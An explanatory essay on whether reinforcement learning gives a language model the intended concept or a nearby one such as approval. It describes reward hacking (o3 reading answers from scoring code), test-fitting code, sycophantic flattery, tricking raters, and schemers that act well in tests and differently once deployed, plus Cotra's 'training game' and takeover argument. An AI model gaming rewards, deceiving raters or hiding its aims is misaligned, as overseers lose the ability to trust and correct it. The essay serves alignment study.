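# Whether reinforcement learning gives an AI the intended human concept or a nearby one, such as approval instead of goodness

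## How a trained model comes to have a goal, and which human concepts could fill it

A large language model, the kind of AI behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text, most of it written by people, and in the process learns many human concepts, such as honesty, kindness, approval and success. Developers then reward some of its behaviour to make it a useful assistant. Which of those concepts comes to guide the finished model is an open question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. For example, developers may hope for a model that aims at correct answers, but one that aims at answers that look correct could earn nearly the same rewards. The difference might show only later, on work that nobody can easily check.

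### From predicting text to earning reward

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model goes through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates what good prediction requires with a short story that a pretrained Claude model helped to complete. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to represent what Linda and David each believe and want, and something of what ambition and friendship are.

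A pretrained model continues documents. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually train it to imitate sample answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour more likely when it receives a high score. Suppose developers use a small firm's request to fix wrong totals in its invoice program as a training task. The model produces several attempts, and a grader, which can be anything that assigns scores, gives each one a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its outputs. In one common method, group relative policy optimization, the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the attempts that earned 1 become more probable and those that earned 0 become less probable.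 The reward sets the direction and size of an adjustment. The model does not accumulate reward, and the number contains no record of why an attempt scored well.

A grader can be a person who reads two replies about the invoice program and picks the better one. Because people are slow, developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict such verdicts, and use its scores instead. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, envision developers training very advanced systems with RL on a reward function learned from human feedback. Code and mathematics also allow automatic checks. Unit tests are short programs that could run the repaired software on sample invoices and compare the totals with known answers. Developers can also combine graders. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which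 motives training favours, analyses a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score.

For many language tasks, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out, there is no single answer that software could check. Developers can then write a list of criteria, a rubric, and have another AI model judge each answer against it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sets out one way to turn the verdicts into a reward. Each criterion has a weight w, and the judge returns a verdict c, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, as a share of the total:

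reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

A rubric for a letter to a customer about a wrong invoice might give 5 points for stating the right amount, 3 for explaining the error and 2 for courtesy. A curt letter with the right amount and no explanation earns 5/10. A courteous letter that explains the error but states the wrong amount also earns 5/10 (3 + 2). Yazdani and colleagues treat such ties as a defect of adding up points, since different patterns of verdicts can produce the same total.

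### What it means to call something a model's goal

A goal here means a property that a model's choices track across situations. Suppose an assistant fixes an error in the firm's program when the user seems open to correction, but leaves it in place when the user has insisted that the arithmetic is fine. Its choices then track the user's pleasure rather than the accuracy of the totals. An assistant can have a goal in this sense without being conscious or having a single objective stored in its weights. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly defines a "motivation" as a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result. The result can be as simple as a closing bracket after every opening one, and the definition doesn't specify the mechanism inside the network.

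Definitions based only on behaviour can be too broad. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does can bring it closer to cheese, so every path is equally good, and random wandering counts as perfect pursuit of cheese. A model's choices therefore track a property only if the model can affect that property and chooses differently when a different action would bring it about.

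Ngo and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a model has an internally represented goal if it represents possible outcomes and predictions about which plans lead to them, and consistently uses both to choose plans that lead to a favoured set of outcomes. They call it an open question how far existing models do this. A model can also have several goals at once under this definition, some that match what people want and some that conflict with it. The looser, behavioural sense of "goal" is enough for most of the evidence about current models, because experimenters can vary the situation and see what the model's choices depend on.

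We speak of a model's goals, and not just its behaviour, to predict what it will do in new situations. Training covers only a limited range of situations, called the training distribution, and people will use the model outside that range. A follow-up to the essay on motivations, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that two models with different motives can behave identically in training and very differently afterwards.

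### Understanding a concept and acting on it

A model can explain honesty perfectly and still base its choices on something else. Similarly, Ngo and colleagues argue that a highly capable model may well understand what its developers want but will not necessarily adopt it as a goal.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes asking OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's code searched the scoring software for the right answer, which was already in memory, and returned it. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for behaviour that scores well without doing the task as intended. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged that its exploits were what users wanted, so some reward hacking may come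 from misunderstanding. The ten "no" answers probably rule out that explanation for the graphics task.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the gap between judgment and action more systematically, with 248 short scenarios. Each scenario went to the same model in two separate calls. In one, the model read about a person and picked which of a few options that person should choose. In the other, it played the person and chose. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office. The average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes, the state pays a bonus if it is below 30, and Dana's job depends on the bonus. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when playing Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, the model took the option it had judged wrong in about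 one in five, more often than in matching versions without the pressure.

Differences in pretraining cannot explain the pattern across models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the gap, but Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 trained from the same pretrained Llama weights, had no gap that the study could detect. The study also detected no gap in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B. In OLMo-3, the gap was already present at the end of supervised fine-tuning, and RL changed it little. So later training determines whether a model acts on a moral concept that it demonstrably has, but RL is not necessarily the stage responsible.

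The study probably exaggerates the gap between the models' judgments and actions somewhat, because they reasoned in writing before judging but had to act by giving a single letter. When OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 could reason about the stakes before acting, their choices moved back towards their own judgments. Reblitz-Richardson then tried scenarios in which obeying a written approval rule would harm someone who was not present. Reasoning still pushed OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards the rule. Their apparent concern for right and wrong may have been largely a tendency to follow stated rules, which usually leads to the same actions.

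All these models are small. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, indicates that the problem extends beyond single-letter choices. According to the survey, the gap between what models know and what they do widens sharply when they work as autonomous agents, and models that scored well on tests of moral judgment have acted destructively in simulated companies when their goals conflicted.

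### Human concepts, and which ones

A trained model's goals may or may not consist of human concepts. Marks and colleagues find it more useful to think of AI systems as something like digital humans than as alien creatures with goals that people could not make sense of, at least for the character that an assistant presents in conversation. Some of their evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into separate features. An autoencoder fitted to a pretrained model usually still works on that model after further training, which suggests that the later stages reuse existing concepts. In one experiment, researchers found a feature that was active on text in which people flatter others. When they artificially raised its activity, the assistant began to flatter.

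Marks and colleagues caution that this evidence could be skewed, because features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that form later. The tools would then miss any alien ones. Anthropic nonetheless assumes that human concepts matter. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, Askell and Carlsmith use words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because they expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default.

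If a model's goals consist of human concepts, it still matters which ones, because approval is as much a human concept as goodness, and human writing is full of both. Pretraining may leave a model leaning more towards one than the other. The model's prior is this leaning before any reward.

The intended concept is the property that developers want a model to care about. A nearby concept is a different human concept that earns the same or nearly the same reward in training. For Askell and Carlsmith, helpfulness means care for people's deep interests and intentions, and they distinguish it from the nearby concept of "pleasing the user". They also concede that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the ideals in their document.

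### Four repairs to an invoice program

The firm's invoice program shows how similar such concepts can be. The program charges sales tax on the full price even when a customer has a discount, so its totals are too high. The developers have five sample invoices with known totals as tests. A reviewer reads the new code and the assistant's explanation but does not run anything. The user reads only the explanation. "Pleases the user" refers to the user's reaction on reading it, before the firm sends any invoices.

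Consider four outputs that the assistant might produce:

- **Right and tidy.** The assistant corrects the calculation and explains the change in two friendly sentences.
- **Right but unwelcome.** It makes the same correction and tells the user bluntly that the user's own edit last month caused the error.
- **Wrong but convincing.** It rewrites the code neatly and explains it with confidence, but the new version miscalculates invoices with two tax rates. One of the five sample invoices has two rates.
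- **Wrong but written to fit the tests.** It stores the five known totals, prints them whenever those invoices come up, and leaves the faulty calculation alone. Its explanation mentions the stored totals.

| Output | Works as the user needs | Looks correct to a reviewer | Passes the tests | Pleases the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and tidy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right but unwelcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
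| Wrong but convincing | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrong but written to fit the tests | No | No | Yes | No |

No two columns are the same, so the four concepts are different goals. A model that aims only to pass the tests has no reason to prefer a real repair to the stored totals. If it aims to please the user instead, it has a reason to prefer the convincing error to the blunt correction. This preference is called sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.

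Reward-seeking means choosing actions by what the model believes the grader rewards, so the column of answers it matches depends on the grader. It would match the third column if the grader were unit tests and the fourth if it were the user's rating.

The right and tidy repair has a "yes" in every column. A model acting on any of the four concepts could produce it and would earn the same reward, so rewarding this repair does not distinguish among the concepts.

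## Why the reward does not settle which concept is learned

The argument that much of training fails to distinguish among such concepts, as rewarding the tidy repair does, rests on four premises:

1. Pretraining supplies many related concepts.
2. The reward depends only on what the grader observes.
3. In training, the concepts mostly recommend the same behaviour.
4. Where they recommend different behaviour, the grader's errors earn more reward for the nearby concept than for the intended one.

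If only the first three are true, the intended and nearby concepts earn the same reward, and the model's prior determines which one it learns. If the fourth is also true, the reward favours the nearby concept and can eventually outweigh a prior that favours the intended one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes "goal misgeneralisation", in which a model takes the wrong general lesson from its training data, from "goal misspecification", in which the goal that people give it is an imperfect proxy for what they want.

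### Related concepts and a limited view

Reward can strengthen a model's tendency to act on a concept only if the model has the concept. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between the researchers Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, uses happiness as its example. Wentworth expects an AI to form a roughly human concept of happiness from unlabelled data, because the concept is useful for predicting the world. An AI trained on human ratings will also form a concept of the rating process, and Wentworth thinks it will end up pursuing high ratings even though it understands happiness too.

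Tyre objects that an AI may learn the rival concept too late. Early in training, it has no clear model of how its raters work, so the ratings would first shape simpler rules such as "don't hurt the humans", and some of these might persist. This is a good objection when the rival concept is as specific as "whatever this grader rewards". It is weaker when the rival is approval or looking correct, because a language model learns those concepts from human writing before any grader scores its output.

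The second premise is nearly self-evident. The reviewer of the invoice program reads the code without running it, so a sound repair and a faulty one that read equally well must receive the same reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model was trained to answer questions about charts with a reward that checked only the format of its answers. The reward rose 4.7-fold, but accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. When the reward also depended on the answer itself, each unit of reward brought more than four times as much accuracy.

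More training on the same reward does not tell the model which concept its designers intended. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in small grid worlds where the visible reward differs from what the designers want. The models followed the visible reward, and RL did not correct this. Larger models (up to 14 billion parameters), different prompts and changes to the training algorithm made no real difference either.

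Developers can help a grader distinguish more outputs, for instance by letting it run the code or read the model's reasoning, but it still scores outputs rather than motives. Training does affect motives indirectly, because it strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action. Rewarding the tidy repair therefore strengthens whichever motive produced it, whether concern for accurate invoices or a wish to please the user. This explains how a good motive could survive training, but not how the model came to have it.

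### Finite evidence and the tie

Philosophers discussed the general problem long before language models existed. In 1955 Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things that are examined before a certain date and are green, and to things that are not examined before then and are blue. Every green emerald examined before that date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Saul Kripke's example from 1982 is "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their past answers fit both addition and quus.

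People still learn "green" and "plus" easily because they start with a strong leaning towards the ordinary rule. Relying on the same leaning for a model's goals would be rash, because approval is an ordinary concept, unlike grue, which is artificial and almost never used.

The third premise is also less secure than the second. Developers can break the tie between the concepts by including training tasks where they lead to different actions. Repairing the invoice program is one such task, because the blunt but correct repair gives the user working code without pleasing them. How varied these tasks need to be is an empirical question, and the classic evidence comes from a video game.

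### CoinRun and its successors

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The levels varied in layout, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one that earned reward.

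The agent might have learned to reach the end wall rather than to move right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 trials. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. The same training run had therefore produced two different proxies, moving right in the part that chooses actions and reaching the wall in the part that estimates reward.

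In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Both choices were consistent with its training, but it went for the gem 89% of the time. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests with keys, and chests were plentiful in training. When keys were plentiful instead, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them, even those they did not need.

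In CoinRun, goal generalization improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. Agents needed more variety in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues moved the target, a piece of cheese, around a growing region in one corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

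Success rates can also overstate how well an agent has learned the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a standard agent obtained the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The difference could be because the standard agent avoided monsters and lava better.

CoinRun is good evidence that a correct reward does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. It is weaker evidence about language models, because its agents were small networks that had never learned human concepts from text. The remedy, more varied training, also depended on a reward that was always right about coins. Variety can separate being correct from looking correct only if the grader correctly judges the cases where the two differ, which are the cases where appearances are misleading.

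A language model brings its own associations to such games. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door. When the experimenters removed the door, the useless key still influenced the agent's behaviour. They conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, the key's influence came from what the model had learned earlier, not from reward for collecting keys in this task.

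### Misleading features with an accurate grader

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) studied whether accurate labels would solve the problem in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an AI on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In their simplified model, people's preferences depend only on real quality, and the AI scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. Even so, training can put weight on a feature that is only correlated with quality.

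Suppose there are two features, quality and polish. Let q and p be the preferred answer's average lead over the rejected one in quality and in polish. Let r be the average product of the two leads, in units that make the average squared lead 1 for each feature. If training makes only small changes to the scores, the general solution reduces to:

weight added to polish = (2/β) × (p − rq) / (1 − r²)

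Here β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Take q = 0.8 and p = 0.7, and suppose that polish indicates which answer is better but not by how much. Then r = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Polish gets a weight of 0.37 and quality a weight of 0.59, each multiplied by 2/β. More data of the same kind would make the estimates of these weights more precise but would not remove the weight on polish.

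The weight on polish is zero if p = rq. This happens, for example, when polish rises in proportion to quality, apart from unrelated noise. The theorem holds only "generically", which allows such exceptions, so a correlation alone does not guarantee a misplaced weight.

The effect also appears in experiments. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the same research, describes how a small Llama model learned to choose between hotels. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities, but in training it had a correlation of 0.99 with irrelevant features such as the street number, which is far stronger than most correlations developers would meet. The model chose correctly 92% of the time while the correlation held, 74% when the experimenters removed it and 64% when they reversed it. In another network, accuracy under reversed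 correlations stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

When two concepts earn the same reward in training, which one the AI learns depends on the biases of the training method as well as those from pretraining. Langosco and colleagues similarly concluded from agents trained on the video game CoinRun that when many goals fit the training data, the goal an agent learns depends on the biases of the network and algorithm.

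### When the grader is wrong

The fourth premise is that graders make systematic mistakes. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Random errors would lower every policy's reward about equally, but systematic errors favor any policy that anticipates them. For example, a reviewer who always overlooks invoices with two tax rates gives full marks to a model that ignores those invoices. "Looks correct to this reviewer" then explains the reviewer's scores better than "is correct" does.

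Yudkowsky then claims that an AI which perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the raters. Wentworth points out in the dialogue that this describes what would happen if an AI pursued ratings very effectively, and does not show that training on ratings produces an AI with that goal. Wentworth's argument that it does is simpler. Whenever making people happy and getting high ratings require different actions during training, pursuing the ratings earns more reward.

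Tyre asks why a slightly wrong reward should be so harmful. Wentworth answers that human ratings are very wrong in many situations, and that a slight inaccuracy would be fine if the ratings were roughly right everywhere. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a modest error can cause such harm, using the example of people who reward a step towards a goal as if it were valuable in itself.

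In a hypothetical case, an agent can wait, prepare or reach a goal. Waiting is worth 0, preparing is worth −1 and reaching the goal is worth 100, but after each success the agent must wait about 100 steps before it can prepare again. An agent that keeps returning to the goal averages about 1 point per step. If raters give preparing 5 points because it leads to something good, the agent can earn 5 points per step by preparing forever instead of reaching the goal, even though the true value of doing so is −1 per step.

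Marklund and colleagues also explain why raters would make this error. People choose partly by what they expect to happen later. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may eat them for their health. A common method of learning rewards from choices assumes that the choices reflect only what people get at the time, so it rewards the means as if they were the goal. The severe result occurs only in an environment like this one, where the agent can easily repeat the means but can rarely reach the goal.

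There is some direct evidence that RL leads models to exploit grader errors. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* compared models before and after RL and found that samples whose reward had risen were more likely than samples overall to exploit the grader. Grader mistakes can therefore account for a disproportionate share of an increase in reward.

### How a small reward difference can outweigh a prior

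The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any real model. Suppose that a model follows one of two policies, and that the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the one guided by the intended concept. Both policies earn full reward on 98% of tasks. On the other 2%, the grader wrongly gives 1 to the nearby policy and 0 to the intended one, so the average rewards are 1.00 and 0.98. Each update multiplies a policy's influence by exp(0.1 × its average reward). After n updates:

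odds for the intended policy = 9 × exp(−0.1 × 0.02 × n) = 9 × exp(−0.002n)

The odds become even when n = ln 9 / 0.002, which is about 1,100 updates. After another 1,100 they are 9 to 1 in favour of the nearby policy. Other starting points give these results:

| Difference in average reward | Updates to even odds, starting at 9 to 1 | Updates to even odds, starting at 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 1,100 | about 2,300 |
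| 0.001 | about 22,000 | about 46,000 |
| 0 | never | never |

Raising the starting odds from 9 to 99 roughly doubles the time, because the time depends on the logarithm of the odds. Cutting the reward difference to a twentieth makes the time twenty times as long. In this calculation, developers gain more from reducing systematic grader errors than from strengthening the prior by the same proportion, unless training ends before the odds have moved far. If both concepts earn exactly the same reward, the odds never move, and even a weak prior determines which concept is learned.

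The example also assumes that the grader is wrong on every disputed task. If it were right on half of them, both policies would average 0.99. If it were right on three quarters, the intended policy would average 0.995 and the nearby one 0.985, so the reward would reinforce the good prior. The fourth premise therefore requires graders' errors to outnumber or outweigh their correct judgments on the tasks where the concepts differ. This is true almost by definition for a concept such as "looks correct to this reviewer", but it could easily be false for "is long" or "sounds polite".

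Training can reward only behaviour that the model tries, so a policy that starts with no influence on the model's behaviour never gains any, however well it would have scored. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained with AI judges that had known biases. On both datasets in the study, the models learned to exploit biases towards certain words and towards answers that praise themselves. The biased judge's scores kept rising while an unbiased measure levelled off or fell. But the models showed no sign of exploiting a bias about tone on one dataset or a bias about format on the other. The researchers suspect that the relevant behaviour was too rare for the models to discover during training.

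*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends the point to motives. A model tries out different motives as well as different actions, and the reward evaluates only the motives it happens to act on. Many motives can lead to the same high-scoring action, so developers might be able to influence which one accompanies it without lowering the reward.

The calculation simplifies in other ways too. Real policies share the same weights, so strengthening one also changes the other, and the difference between them can grow or shrink. The few dozen tasks behind an update may include none of the disputed ones, so a small average difference is easily lost in noise. Developers also often penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, which can stop the shift before the odds are even.

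### The behavioral selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris give a more general account of which motives training favours. They begin with a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. In their coding example, the agent's actions affect whether the tests pass and what score the reward model gives, which together determine the reward. The reward then determines how much influence the motive behind the actions has in the deployed model. That influence has further effects in the world, such as gaining money or power.

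To assess a motive, one finds its target on the graph and works out whether pursuing that target competently would increase the motive's influence. Mallen and Shlegeris summarise the result as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". For example, a model might want a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If its best method is to pass the tests, it also raises the reward that training uses, so the motive gains influence. If it can edit the log instead, the motive gains nothing. The target must therefore stay correlated with selection even while the model pursues it, which depends on what the model is able to do.

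Three families of motives do as well as possible under this graph. Fitness-seekers, who include reward-seekers, want influence in deployment or something that closely causes it, such as reward. Schemers want a later consequence, for instance power to pursue some long-term aim, and score well in training because that helps them reach deployment. "Kludges" are mixtures of narrower motives that together earn the maximum reward, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the reward model in conversation.

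Most of the nearby concepts in the invoice example would be parts of a kludge. None has to be maximally fit by itself. For example, a model that cares only about tests neglects the reward model's score. After training, a schemer would look for chances to gain power, while a kludge might just keep writing code that fits the tests.

An AI with the intended motives usually earns less than the maximum reward because the reward contains errors. Suppose one of the five sample invoices lists a wrong total as the known answer. A correct repair passes four tests, while a program that reproduces the wrong total passes all five. Any such error favours motives other than doing what the developers want. Mallen and Shlegeris expect accurate rewards to become harder to provide as tasks become more difficult.

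However, a motive can survive training even if it earns less than the maximum reward. Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to evidence in Bayesian reasoning, which changes how probable each hypothesis is but does not necessarily rule out all but the best-fitting one. Current models do not maximize reward, and many probably finish RL without ever trying some of the hacks that would have earned more of it. An intended motive could also keep most of the influence on behavior while a few minor motives take over in the cases where the reward is wrong.

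Training with a faulty reward might change a model's beliefs instead of its goals. A model that loses reward for refusing to copy a wrong test answer could conclude that the developers want it copied. It would then still be trying to do what they want, and would stop copying wrong answers once they convinced it that they didn't want this.

Developers add another round of selection when they test models and retrain or discard those that behave badly. This works against a simple reward-seeker, which would behave harmfully if the developers openly offered a high reward for it. But it also favours schemers that can recognise a test and behave well in it.

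### The order of training

Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their model would help little if motives depended heavily on the order of events in training. For example, an AI penalized early on for a crude hack might never try a subtler one that would have escaped detection. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of dependence in simple agents.

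Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents learned to seek one object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 then learned to seek a second. Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects, across 276 possible pairs, and recorded which it reached first. Nothing in training had required an agent to rank objects, yet their choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some of the pairs, one per object, correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

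Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour, which again reflects the network's biases. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even when they no longer helped. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent developed a much weaker preference for the new feature than it otherwise would have. An agent trained to seek red crosses and then black crosses could succeed in the second stage by continuing to seek crosses, so the reward did little to teach it a preference for black.

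If language models behave similarly, a model that first earns reward by pleasing users may learn little concern for correctness from later tasks where correct answers also please them. For the same reason, a model that learned the intended concept first would tend to keep it. The evidence is indirect, since Brown and Young used small image-processing networks, mazes and one random seed per agent. A version of their predictive model that ignored the order of the stages performed almost as well as the full one, so order explained only a modest part of the differences between agents.

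Researchers have begun looking for comparable regularities in language models. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studies when training a model on data that encodes some values leads it to express others in its behaviour. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites findings that explicitly linking a behaviour to the value behind it improves how later fine-tuning generalises. This suggests that developers can alter a model's prior before applying any reward.

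## Approval and goodness

When the grader is a person, the reward is itself a record of approval. Approval is therefore the most obvious rival to goodness as the concept that a model learns to act on. But people use the word for several different things, and some are much closer to goodness than others:

- *Momentary pleasure* is how the user feels on reading the reply.
- *A rating* is the score that someone records. The rater can be the user or a stranger whom the developers pay to compare replies.
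- *Informed approval* is what a person would approve of if they knew all the relevant facts, including what the reply will lead to and how the model arrived at it.
- *Reflective approval* is what they would approve of if they had also corrected the faults in their own reasoning and values, such as inconsistency or favouritism.
- *Goodness* is what is actually good, whether or not anyone would approve of it.

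Pleasure and ratings can differ, because a correction may annoy a user who still gives it a thumbs-up for being useful. Informed and reflective approval can also differ, because a person can know all the facts and still approve of something they would reject on reflection. A slave trader in 1750 could have known everything about a voyage, including how the captives suffered, and still have approved of advice that made it more profitable.

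### Three test cases

| Behaviour | Pleases now | Good rating | Informed approval | Reflective approval | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a patient plainly that a biopsy shows cancer | No | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Praising a man's bad poems when he will never find out | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Open to dispute | Open to dispute |
| Tricking a rater into entering a thumbs-up | No | Yes | No | No | No |

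A patient asks an assistant to explain a biopsy report that contains bad news. The patient may give the reply a low rating at first but would probably be grateful for it after successful treatment. Developers could bring the rating closer to informed approval just by collecting it later. Pleasing the patient still matters somewhat, since a good reply also breaks the news gently.

Waiting does not help with the poems, because the man never shows them to anyone. He never learns that the praise was false, so his rating stays high. Most people want praise to be true, so he would probably object if he knew. Philosophers disagree about whether the flattery is good for him. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, can say that it is. Others think that deception leaves a person worse off even if they never discover it. A model that aims at high ratings will flatter him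 whether or not it is good for him.

In the *Appendices* to a 2022 essay, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines a model that tricks its raters into entering a thumbs-up without approving of anything. Its output looks like routine instructions and tells them to enter the thumbs-up as an attention check.

Slower manipulation is harder to classify. If a model persuades someone over many conversations that honesty is overrated, that person may still approve of its lies after learning all the facts. Informed approval is a useful standard only if it is based on the values the person had before the manipulation, or would have reached without it.

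### Plato's question and the ideal observer

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro tells Socrates that the pious is what the gods love. Socrates points out that the gods disagree, so the same act could be both pious and impious, and Euthyphro changes his definition to what all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro agrees that they love it because it is pious. In that case, their love cannot be what makes it pious, even if they love every pious act and nothing else. Likewise, if a model's raters approved of every honest answer and nothing else, their approval would still not be what made those answers honest.

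Some philosophers explain goodness as the approval of a judge better than any actual person. In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say, roughly, that any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine each one vividly. The observer has no personal stake, no special feelings for anyone and no inconsistent attitudes, but is otherwise a normal human being. On this theory, reflective approval and goodness are the same, so a model that aimed at reflective approval would have the intended goal.

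Richard Brandt objected that two observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently, in which case the theory doesn't determine what is good. Plato's question also applies to Firth's observer. If the observer approves of relieving pain because of what pain is like, then what pain is like seems to make relieving it good, and the observer's approval adds nothing. A defender of Firth can answer that "good" just means "what such an observer would approve of".

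Actual approval is a different concept from goodness, however this dispute is settled. A tired annotator comparing two replies meets only one of Firth's conditions, that of being a normal human. So even the theory that ties goodness most closely to approval is not about the approval that a grader can record. The main exception is taste. If a user asks which of two logos they will like better, their own reaction settles the question.

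### Saints, sycophants and schemers

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) compares the people who train a powerful AI to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child cannot check references and has to rely on interviews and work trials. Some applicants are saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Some are sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are schemers, who want the company for their own purposes.

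All of them can do well in the trial. If the child picks the applicant whose strategy sounds best, a sycophant can offer a terrible strategy that sounds good to an eight-year-old. If the child picks the applicant whose decisions are most like the child's own, a sycophant will decide as an eight-year-old would and ruin the company. A schemer can pass either test and then behave differently once hired.

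A saint aims for something like the child's informed approval, while a sycophant aims for the child's pleasure or rating. A schemer seeks approval only as a means to other goals. Cotra's example of an AI sycophant is a financial adviser that earns approval when its customers seem to make money, and so learns to put them into Ponzi schemes that show high returns on paper.

The 2021 essay leaves open which kind of model would come out of training. In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra argues that it would probably not be a saint. She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on many kinds of task, with rewards that depend largely on human judgment. Alex becomes good at planning and learns how its raters think and that it is in training. Like Wentworth, Cotra expects a policy of honesty to bring less reward because raters make mistakes. For example, if the Catholic Church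 had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have received more reward by hiding or softening its evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun.

Alex could also gain from raters' mistakes in milder ways. It could present itself as kinder or more hard-working than it is, adopt the rater's politics, or do harm that people tend to overlook, such as harming a great many people slightly. The policy that gets the most reward is therefore to look as desirable as possible and to depart from what people intend whenever that increases reward. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

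Cotra argues that better raters would change how Alex, her hypothetical AI, plays the "training game" of doing whatever gets the most reward, but would not stop it from playing, because Alex would adapt to whatever mistakes those raters still make. Honesty could at best match the reward from playing the game, and only if training contained no situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would get more reward.

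Cotra does not assume that Alex values reward for its own sake, since a model with other aims could play the training game too. Cotra concludes that AI would more likely than not take over if this method worked at scale and companies raced ahead with it, taking only basic precautions. The argument about raters does not depend on that conclusion. Cotra grants that flattery and white lies in the laboratory would do limited harm, much as they do among people.

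### Objections to Cotra's argument

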